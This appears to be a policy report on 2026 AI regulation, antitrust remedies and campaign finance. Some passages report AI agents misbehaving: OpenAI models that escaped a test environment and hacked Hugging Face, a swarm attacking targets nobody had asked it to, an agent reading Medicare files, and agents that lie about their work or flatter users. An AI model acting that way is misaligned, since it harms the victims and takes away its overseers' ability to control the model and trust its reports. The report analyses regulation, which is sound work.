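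New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). By then, legislators had weakened it by cutting the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. They also dropped a requirement to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Unlike California, New York will have a new state office that is paid for by developers and can write further rules. Legislators would find it harder to cut this office's funding than if it depended on the general budget.

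The European Union's AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists the basic duties: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, try to make them misbehave and assess the dangers. A voluntary code of practice explains how, and companies that comply with it are presumed to comply with the Act (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

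| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers above the same revenue threshold | All providers, with extra duties for systemic risk |
| Heaviest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
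| Known penalties by early December 2026 | None | Not yet in force | None |

The fines differ enormously. In August, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). A company of that size earns $1 million in about eight minutes, whereas 3 percent of its annual revenue is almost $2 billion. SB 53's penalties alone would not outweigh the gain from releasing an important model a week early, although Californian officials could allege many violations at once and a company might fear the publicity more than the fine.

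### More documents, and promises that keep changing

OpenAI published its SB 53 framework in May 2026, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges at least three violations of the law during the year. Its first complaint, which OpenAI also disputed, concerned an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

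OpenAI says it is confident that it complied, and it did assess the new models under its older Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's own agents had just demonstrated. If that is right, the missing tiers left a gap in how OpenAI assessed the models' risks.

Because of SB 53, OpenAI may have broken a law and not just a promise. That is a real gain, but the law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company whose framework had never mentioned loss of control could not be accused of failing to grade that risk.

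Companies can also change their promises after making them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether a reader would notice. Zhu traced 710 commitments in twelve developers' public safety frameworks through twelve revisions. In 64 percent of the material changes (95 percent confidence interval 59 to 69), the developer's account of the revision did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. If a vague mention counts as disclosure, the figure falls to 30 percent. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were more open about strengthening a promise than weakening one.

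A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu counted a change that went both ways as a weakening, which raises the share of weakenings. Some of the revisions also predate SB 53, so the study can't show whether the law made developers more or less candid. It does identify a gap in the California law, which requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but not a list of what changed. Anthropic voluntarily publishes marked-up copies of its responsible scaling policy, and in the one such revision that Zhu traced in full, the markings showed all five material changes. Anthropic also publishes a list of changes to a separate compliance document, but outsiders can't check that list because the company has withdrawn three earlier versions.

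Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post summaries of their training data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that such summaries often can't serve the purposes legislators had in mind. An author who wants to know whether a developer copied a particular book learns little from a statement that the data include copyrighted works. Officials can't easily check the statement either, because a model may have learned from a book without reproducing a passage from it.

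### What officials have enforced

SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), but OpenAI made it public anyway. SB 53 and similar rules do require developers to file private periodic reports about their internal models, as described in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), but these reports are no substitute for promptly notifying the victim.

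In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI's proposal covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. The Medicare breach might qualify because the agent read parts of internal program files. However, a company could argue that those files were not confidential. A developer that proposes the definition of a serious incident has some control over how many it will have to report.

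California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes his claims that the company is a public nuisance and that it misled people about safety. Both claims rest on general law rather than an AI statute. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, which could cost the company far more than SB 53's fines.

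OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. This defence relies on the swap question. OpenAI may be right about the cause, but a court can order one company to stop causing harm even if others continue, as it can with polluters.

Other officials have done the same. Florida sued OpenAI under product liability law (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*), and by November at least eight states had suits pending over harm from its chatbot. A coalition of attorneys general told the company to preserve its records and to stop the kind of testing that led to the hack until it could show that it was safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

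The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, is also investigating, using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported later that month that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC has not announced any finding, but Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

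These cases give some support to the view that existing law can handle AI. They also suggest that disclosure has a use its critics overlook, because a deception case needs a public statement to compare with what the company did. The weakness of general law is that it acts late. Bonta sued four months after the Hugging Face hack, and a court may take years to decide.

California has added more rules. In September, Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits, but the deadline for the register of approved auditors is 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Nine days later, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he was reviving parts of the vetoed SB 1047. The supposed speed of firm-level regulation depends a good deal on the type of rule.

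In Europe, the Commission's AI Office gained stronger powers on 2 August 2026 and can now evaluate models and restrict access to them, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of the riskiest models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Nobody outside the Commission can yet tell whether those questions will lead to orders or fines.

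Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on the new powers, includes his complaint and describes delays in the rest of the Act. Duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point.

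Structural reformers can cite the postponement as evidence that industry weakens rules before they take effect, but the unreadiness of national governments explains it equally well. More competition between AI companies would not have made those governments ready.

So far these laws have clearly affected companies' paperwork, but there is much less evidence that they have changed how companies behave. The clearest changes in 2026 came after the hack, when OpenAI paused some training, made its test environments stricter and increased its monitoring. The company may have feared regulators as well as embarrassment, but SB 53 required none of these changes.

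### Whether rules entrench large firms

David Sacks, the investor and former White House adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of seeking rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, mostly by exempting firms below a certain size. The AI laws are too new to settle the dispute, but Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, has a longer record.

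Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside companies, or vendors, that websites use for services such as advertising and counting visitors. They recorded the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular websites before and after the law took effect. Within a week, the number of vendors per site fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, as measured by a version of the HHI. Much of the increase came from the growing shares of vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

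The main comparison is between the same websites before and after the deadline. A clean control group is hard to find because the law applies to sites anywhere that target or track people in Europe. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed over 110,000 sites and found that Google gained market share and that even sites outside the law's reach cut their use of vendors. Treating those sites as unaffected would therefore make the effect look too small.

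By the end of 2018, both the fall in vendors and the rise in concentration had largely disappeared in Johnson and colleagues' data, except in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely. This weakens both sides' arguments, since overall the law neither gave Google lasting control of the market nor permanently reduced the number of companies receiving visitors' data. Websites apparently used fewer vendors for as long as they expected someone to check, and concentration stayed higher where they did so for longer.

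Small developers seem to have fared worse. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that half as many new apps entered in the following quarters. With an economic model comparing the long-run market with and without the law, they estimated that it reduced both app use and consumers' benefit from apps by about a third.

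These estimates again rely mainly on timing, so anything else that changed in the store in 2018 could distort them. The estimate of the long-run loss comes from a model, because the data stop a year and a half after the law began, and it leaves out the value of better privacy. Losing a third of apps may matter little, because many have hardly any users. The drop in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed.

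These numbers don't apply directly to SB 53, because the GDPR binds a student with one app as well as Google. Its main concession to organisations with fewer than 250 employees is limited relief from record-keeping. SB 53 and RAISE impose their main duties only above $500 million in revenue, so compliance costs can't drive a start-up out of business. The EU's basic duties for general-purpose models have no such revenue threshold, so they carry more of the GDPR's risk to small firms.

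Size thresholds can discourage firms from growing. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that French firms cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin to apply. Few AI companies would keep their revenue below $500 million to avoid publishing a framework, but more might do so to avoid needing an expensive licence. Exempting small companies also doesn't stop customers from choosing larger ones. Websites chose which vendors to drop, and a hospital choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a supplier with audited paperwork, even if the law exempted smaller suppliers from the audit.

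### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Sacks calls a federal AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Amodei prefers the comparison with aviation, where governments have certified aircraft for about a century. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, calculated passengers' risk of dying in an accident or attack on a commercial flight anywhere in the world:

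| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Flying became almost 40 times safer over this period while the industry grew enormously, so certification need not prevent a technology from growing. It is unclear how much of the safety gain certification caused, because engines, radar, pilot training and accident investigation all improved at the same time. Barnett and Reig Torra also found that the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was about 36 times that in the safest, although airlines in both groups fly many of the same certified types. Safety evidently also depends a great deal on how airlines maintain and fly their planes after certification, and on how closely officials supervise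 the airlines.

Flying on American airlines kept getting safer after 1978, when Congress let the airlines compete on fares and routes but kept the safety rules. Financial pressure still appears to have had some effect. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that less profitable American airlines had more accidents, especially the smaller ones. This is a correlation, but it is what the racing argument would predict, and it appeared even under strict rules.

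The worst recent failure of certification involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing launched the plane in 2011, months after its only large rival, Airbus, announced a more fuel-efficient version of the A320. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Those sensors gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

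The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane, but Boeing's employees did much of the work. The agency has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it lets manufacturers' staff check designs on its behalf. By late 2016 it had handed 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, cites a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did such work. Of those who responded, 39 percent said they had perceived undue pressure. The report also describes Boeing's promise to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a reason to play down the MCAS software. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two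 of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Both diagnoses fit Boeing. Competition from Airbus hurried the company, and because Boeing was the only American maker of large airliners, the FAA had nobody else to turn to for expertise or planes. But Airbus faced the same rivalry, under a European system that also delegates work to manufacturers, and produced no comparable disaster. A single comparison between two firms is weak evidence, though it suggests that Boeing's own choices mattered.

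After the first crash, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected MAX fleet might suffer 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded them within a day of the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. A regulator's power to stop a product does little good if the regulator hesitates to use it against a company it depends on. Amodei's proposal would give an American agency that power over a handful of AI developers, each of which would know far more about its models than the agency would.

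In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf. In January 2024 a panel nevertheless blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. Nobody died, and this time the agency limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month. It kept the limit until October 2025, when it allowed 42 after inspecting the company's production lines.

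## What changes to market structure and campaign money have achieved

The FAA found Boeing hard to discipline partly because the United States had no other maker of large airliners. Structural reformers would rather change such a market than supervise the company that dominates it. Governments have opened monopolies to competition, offered public alternatives and limited political money. Most of the evidence on these reforms comes from industries other than AI, and researchers have measured the effects of only a few.

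### Two cases against Bell

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T's Bell System ran most American telephone service. It also owned Western Electric, which made its equipment, and Bell Labs, which did its research. The government sued in January 1949, alleging that Bell shut other manufacturers out of the equipment market. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. The decree left Bell intact but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

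*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. It found that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. A 2017 version put the overall rise at 17 percent and attributed it mainly to young and small companies. Innovation probably did not rise in telecommunications because Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric. A rival with a better switchboard could use Bell's patents but had few potential customers.

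The government sued AT&T again in November 1974, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984. This time innovation rose within telecommunications. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American inventors' telecommunications patents increased by 19 percent, driven by companies unrelated to Bell. Bell's successors patented less than before but produced as many top inventions, so the break-up does not seem to have ruined Bell's research.

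The two cases suggest that sharing a dominant company's technology does little for its direct rivals while it still controls their route to customers. An AI start-up with free access to Google's research would still need computing capacity and a way to reach users. But two cases are limited evidence, and computers and microchips were also changing telecommunications in the 1980s. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), by researchers who studied the break-up, says there is little evidence on break-ups of dominant firms and warns of "potentially enormous costs". Patent counts also do not measure safety or political influence, and later mergers rebuilt much of the concentration.

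### Google and the American courts

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over its dominance of internet search. Google was paying phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers to make it the default search engine. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022 (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

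In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, which carries about 20 percent of American searches. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), he found that the government had not shown that milder remedies would fail, and that Google's dominance owed a good deal to lawful conduct, such as having the best search engine. He also expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky", because Chrome depends on Google's engineers and systems.

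The final judgment of December 2025 instead changes the terms of competition with Google for six years. Google must share with approved rivals parts of its search index and data on what users click. It must also supply them with search results for five years while they build their own systems. It may still pay to be the default, but not for exclusivity, and each deal can last only one year.

Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) explains that the judgment also covers Google's AI assistant Gemini, its successors and any similar Google product. Google can't require a phone maker to install Gemini as a condition of receiving payments for search, and a phone maker can choose a different default for each device. A company such as OpenAI could therefore bid every year to be the default assistant on a phone. AI companies that compete with Google can also apply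 for the shared data, but they may not train language models on the search results Google supplies.

AI also gave Mehta a reason for restraint. He wrote, in an opinion reproduced in Picker's *Antitrust* (2025), that generative AI "changed the course of this case", because chatbots might challenge Google where older search engines had failed. But the chatbot market had its own dominant firm. Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies* calls the AI market at the time of the remedies trial "genuinely competitive", but reports that OpenAI had about 85 percent of American users, Gemini 7 percent and Claude 3 percent. Those shares produce an HHI of almost 7,300, about four times the official threshold for high concentration. Public Knowledge argues more convincingly that positions had not yet solidified, so a remedy could still affect who wins.

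It is too early to know whether the judgment works. Most of it was due to take effect in mid-2026, and in October Google was still telling the court that the government's proposed measures went too far (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly ruling. The states want a ban on payments for default placement. They say that without one, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

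A second case, over the software that places advertisements on websites, ended similarly. The government sued in January 2023 and won in April 2025, but in September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to split up the business. According to the Department of Justice (2026), she ordered changes in conduct, including close integration with rivals' products. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts no wins and three losses for federal agencies trying to break up major technology companies. Reformers who want to separate cloud companies from AI developers would probably need a new statute, since judges have refused to split up companies even after finding that they broke the law.

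### Europe's Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets standing duties for "gatekeepers", very large platforms such as Google's and Apple's. Officials don't have to prove monopolisation first, which should make enforcement faster than an antitrust case. Since March 2024, the DMA has required Google to share anonymised search data with competitors.

The European Commission took more than two years to settle what that meant. In July 2026 it issued binding terms that also entitle chatbots with a search function to the data, according to *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026). *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes a long dispute over privacy filters that would have removed most distinct searches from the data. Rivals will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost.

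The licences begin in January 2027, and their effect will depend on how well officials can check Google's figures. Rijo's *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (2026) covers a complaint by the search engine DuckDuckGo that rivals buying the data must pass external audits, while Google reports its own costs and filtering without one. Under the DMA, as under AI safety laws, officials must therefore check a company that knows far more than they do.

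Choice screens, which ask people to pick a browser or search engine, have a longer record. Mozilla reported that daily users of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France after Apple introduced a DMA choice screen. Firefox started from a small share, though, so the increase did not threaten Apple.

In a field experiment on American computer users, described in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) found that making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. When they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, 33 percent of those who accepted preferred to keep it. They also estimated that access to Google's data would raise the rate at which Bing's users click on a result from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. If they are right, sharing data would do little to weaken Google's dominance in search,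 and getting people to try a rival would do more. But a small search engine or a new AI assistant might gain more from Google's data than Bing would, because Bing already has a great deal of its own.

The DMA also has drawbacks for users. European iPhone users had to wait until spring 2025 for Apple's AI features. Apple blamed the law's requirements, though it has an interest in making the law look harmful.

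### Speed, and what a crash could do first

| Reform | Started | Took effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free licences for Bell's patents | Lawsuit, January 1949 | January 1956 | 7 years |
| AT&T break-up | Lawsuit, November 1974 | January 1984 | 9 years |
| Google search remedies | Lawsuit, October 2020 | Judgment in December 2025, most terms due mid-2026 | Over 5 years |
| Google advertising remedies | Lawsuit, January 2023 | Ruling in September 2026 | Over 3½ years |
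| European search-data licences | DMA proposed, December 2020 | January 2027 | 6 years |

Firm-level regulation has been faster. California's SB 53 took effect less than two years after legislators introduced the failed bill that preceded it. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that the search case shows the limits of antitrust in fast-moving markets. ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued, but it had become a plausible rival to Google by the time Judge Mehta chose a remedy. But the delay also let him extend the remedy to AI.

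The DMA's timetable weakens Narechania and Sitaraman's case for rules made in advance. Europe avoided a long trial but still took six years to get from a proposal to the first licence. Much of the delay came from deciding exactly what Google had to hand over, and a duty to share AI research or computing capacity would raise the same problem.

Delay would matter more if the AI boom collapsed. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that a crash could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. He draws on the history of the railroads. American investors built far more track in the nineteenth century than traffic could support. After the panic of 1893, bankruptcy courts oversaw about a quarter of the country's mileage, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined failed lines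 into larger systems. By 1906, a handful of groups controlled about two thirds of the track.

The comparison fits AI in one important respect, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon could survive a crash on the profits from their other businesses, while a developer that relies on investors might have to sell. American merger law makes such a purchase easier to defend if the developer would otherwise fail and has no other reasonable buyer. Blocking the sale would not preserve competition if the developer would then close.

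The railroad analogy is weaker for assets. A railroad line can serve a route for decades, but AI chips and models lose their value within a few years. A buyer might get little lasting advantage from a failed developer's model, although the developer's staff, customers and data-centre contracts could still be valuable. Competition authorities could decide now which buyers they would accept if a developer failed. That would take far less time than a lawsuit.

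### When customers want leniency

Opening a market can make conduct worse when customers reward companies for breaking the rules. Car emissions tests are the clearest example. New York licenses private garages to test cars, and most drivers just want to pass. A garage that passes a high-polluting car keeps a customer who may later pay for repairs, but other people breathe the exhaust.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 New York facilities. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for differences in cars and neighbourhoods. Since 93 percent of cars passed anyway, this amounts to passing roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

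Several comparisons support fraud as the explanation. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby. The effect appeared in cars built before 2001, whose results mechanics could manipulate more easily, but hardly at all in newer cars. New facilities responded to nearby competition about four times as strongly as established ones, presumably because they had to win customers and could not cut prices to do so.

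The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection companies may operate in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) examined over 15 million inspections of older vehicles. When a new competitor entered, the share of cars passing the emissions test at existing companies rose from about 90 to 95 percent, halving the failure rate. Air pollution recorded nearby rose by about 20 percent. Most of the damage came when a monopoly got its first rival, and further competitors added little. This would explain the weak effect in New York, where most garages already had plenty of competition.

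The case of credit ratings is more disputed. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate their risk of default, and they prefer high ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until Fitch grew from under a tenth of ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two older agencies gave higher and less informative ratings in industries where Fitch had grown more. Companies with a poor rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good one where Fitch had a small share of ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share.

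Becker and Milbourn tried to rule out other explanations, such as Fitch growing faster in industries where defaults were hard to predict. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after they controlled for hidden differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a later study of government bonds, found that ratings from the older agencies rose after Fitch gained share but fell after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. Because these findings on credit ratings conflict, emissions testing is the stronger evidence.

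Competition works against the public in these markets because the customer can recognise leniency and benefits from it, while others bear most of the harm. The closest match in AI is the market for outside evaluators. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator is like a driver choosing an inspection station, and more evaluators would give it more chances to find a lenient one. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single inspection company, chosen by competitive tender, or assigning drivers to stations. Assignment removes the reward for leniency without requiring a monopoly, and Anthropic's proposal to assign evaluators to developers at random follows the same logic.

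Misuse fits too, because a customer who wants help with a cyberattack will look for the developer with the weakest safeguards. Few customers want such help, but strict filters also annoy many legitimate customers, who may leave for the same developer. Unreliable agents fit poorly. A business that uses an AI agent suffers directly if the agent lies about its work, so competition should push developers to make their agents honest wherever customers can detect the lies. Flattery falls in between, since users enjoy it at first but later suffer much of the harm themselves.

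The Chilean results also weaken the case for merging a few AI developers to calm competition. If most of the harm appears with the second competitor, going from six developers to four would achieve little, and a break-up in an already competitive market would not make matters much worse. Companies that compete less may still behave badly. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen coordinated to limit the size of the exhaust-cleaning fluid tanks in their diesel cars, which saved boot space and let the cars pollute more.

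### A public model

Apertus, the Swiss model that Sanders and Schneier cite as an alternative to commercial AI, is a test of what a public developer can do. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The federal institutes committed about 20 million Swiss francs over four years to the wider research programme, plus time on a public supercomputer. Anthropic spent several hundred times that sum on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

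The project's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in more than a thousand languages. The developers removed material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including material collected before the owners opted out. They also published the training code and instructions for rebuilding the data. Outsiders can therefore check claims about Apertus that they would have to take on trust from most companies.

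On general-knowledge tests, the larger model roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which was already more than a year old. It was weaker at mathematics and programming. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token, training it took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, one sixteenth of SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. The restrictions on data may have reduced performance somewhat, but the shortage of computing power probably mattered more.

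The telecommunications company Swisscom offers Apertus to Swiss businesses, which may value a model that runs on servers in Switzerland and has documented data sources. There is little evidence that Apertus has drawn many customers away from commercial models. Customers who want to leave an expensive supplier can already download Kimi, which is far more capable. Apertus has done more to show that developers can respect objections to the use of data than to increase competition.

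### Limits on political money

Good evidence on spending caps comes from Brazil, where Congress in 2015 limited what candidates for mayor could spend, using a formula based on earlier campaigns. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) uses a break in the formula to compare similar towns with tighter and looser limits. Tighter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy and relied less on their own money, and fewer incumbents won re-election. Yet the study found no significant short-run improvement in health or education.

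The United States made the opposite change. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that governments can't ban companies and unions from spending independently on elections. About half the states had such bans and had to drop them, so researchers could compare those states with the rest. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) found that the ruling raised Republicans' chance of winning a seat in a state's lower house by about four percentage points. La Raja and Schaffner (2014) had studied decades of earlier state elections and found that spending bans made little difference to who won.

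*Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) found that states that lost their bans on independent corporate election spending after *Citizens United* adopted friendlier policies on issues that affect companies broadly, but did not shift on policies with little effect on companies. This is some of the best evidence for the political argument because it connects a change in the rules on money to a change in policy. The Republican wave of 2010 could still explain part of the effect if it was stronger in the states that had bans, although the comparison was designed to allow for earlier trends.

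Reversing *Citizens United* would let legislators restrict political spending by companies such as Meta, but not by the wealthy individuals who provide much of Leading the Future's budget. A separate Supreme Court ruling has protected spending by individuals since 1976. A ban on corporate money might even increase the influence of founders and investors rich enough to pay for campaigns themselves.

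## The 2026 dispute over letting AI companies agree to slow down

Most structural reforms try to increase competition between companies. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies became more open to agreeing with one another to slow down for the sake of safety. Such agreements would reduce competition and risk violating antitrust law, so people who wanted slower AI development came into conflict with people who wanted a more competitive market.

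### From an essay to a lawsuit

The dispute grew out of Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, a 4 June essay on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic warned that AI able to build its own successors might be harder to control. It wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

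Meanwhile, some members of Congress were drafting an antitrust exemption for AI companies, mainly with China in mind. Representative Bob Latta proposed one in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. On 23 July Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, with a companion in the House. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and quotes supporters as different as Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had at one stage also secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill.

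The idea became much more prominent in mid-September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress across the industry. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the Hugging Face hack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He argued that such a delay would have achieved little in 2023 because models were then too weak to misbehave in ways researchers could learn from.

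Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step raised the antitrust problem, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

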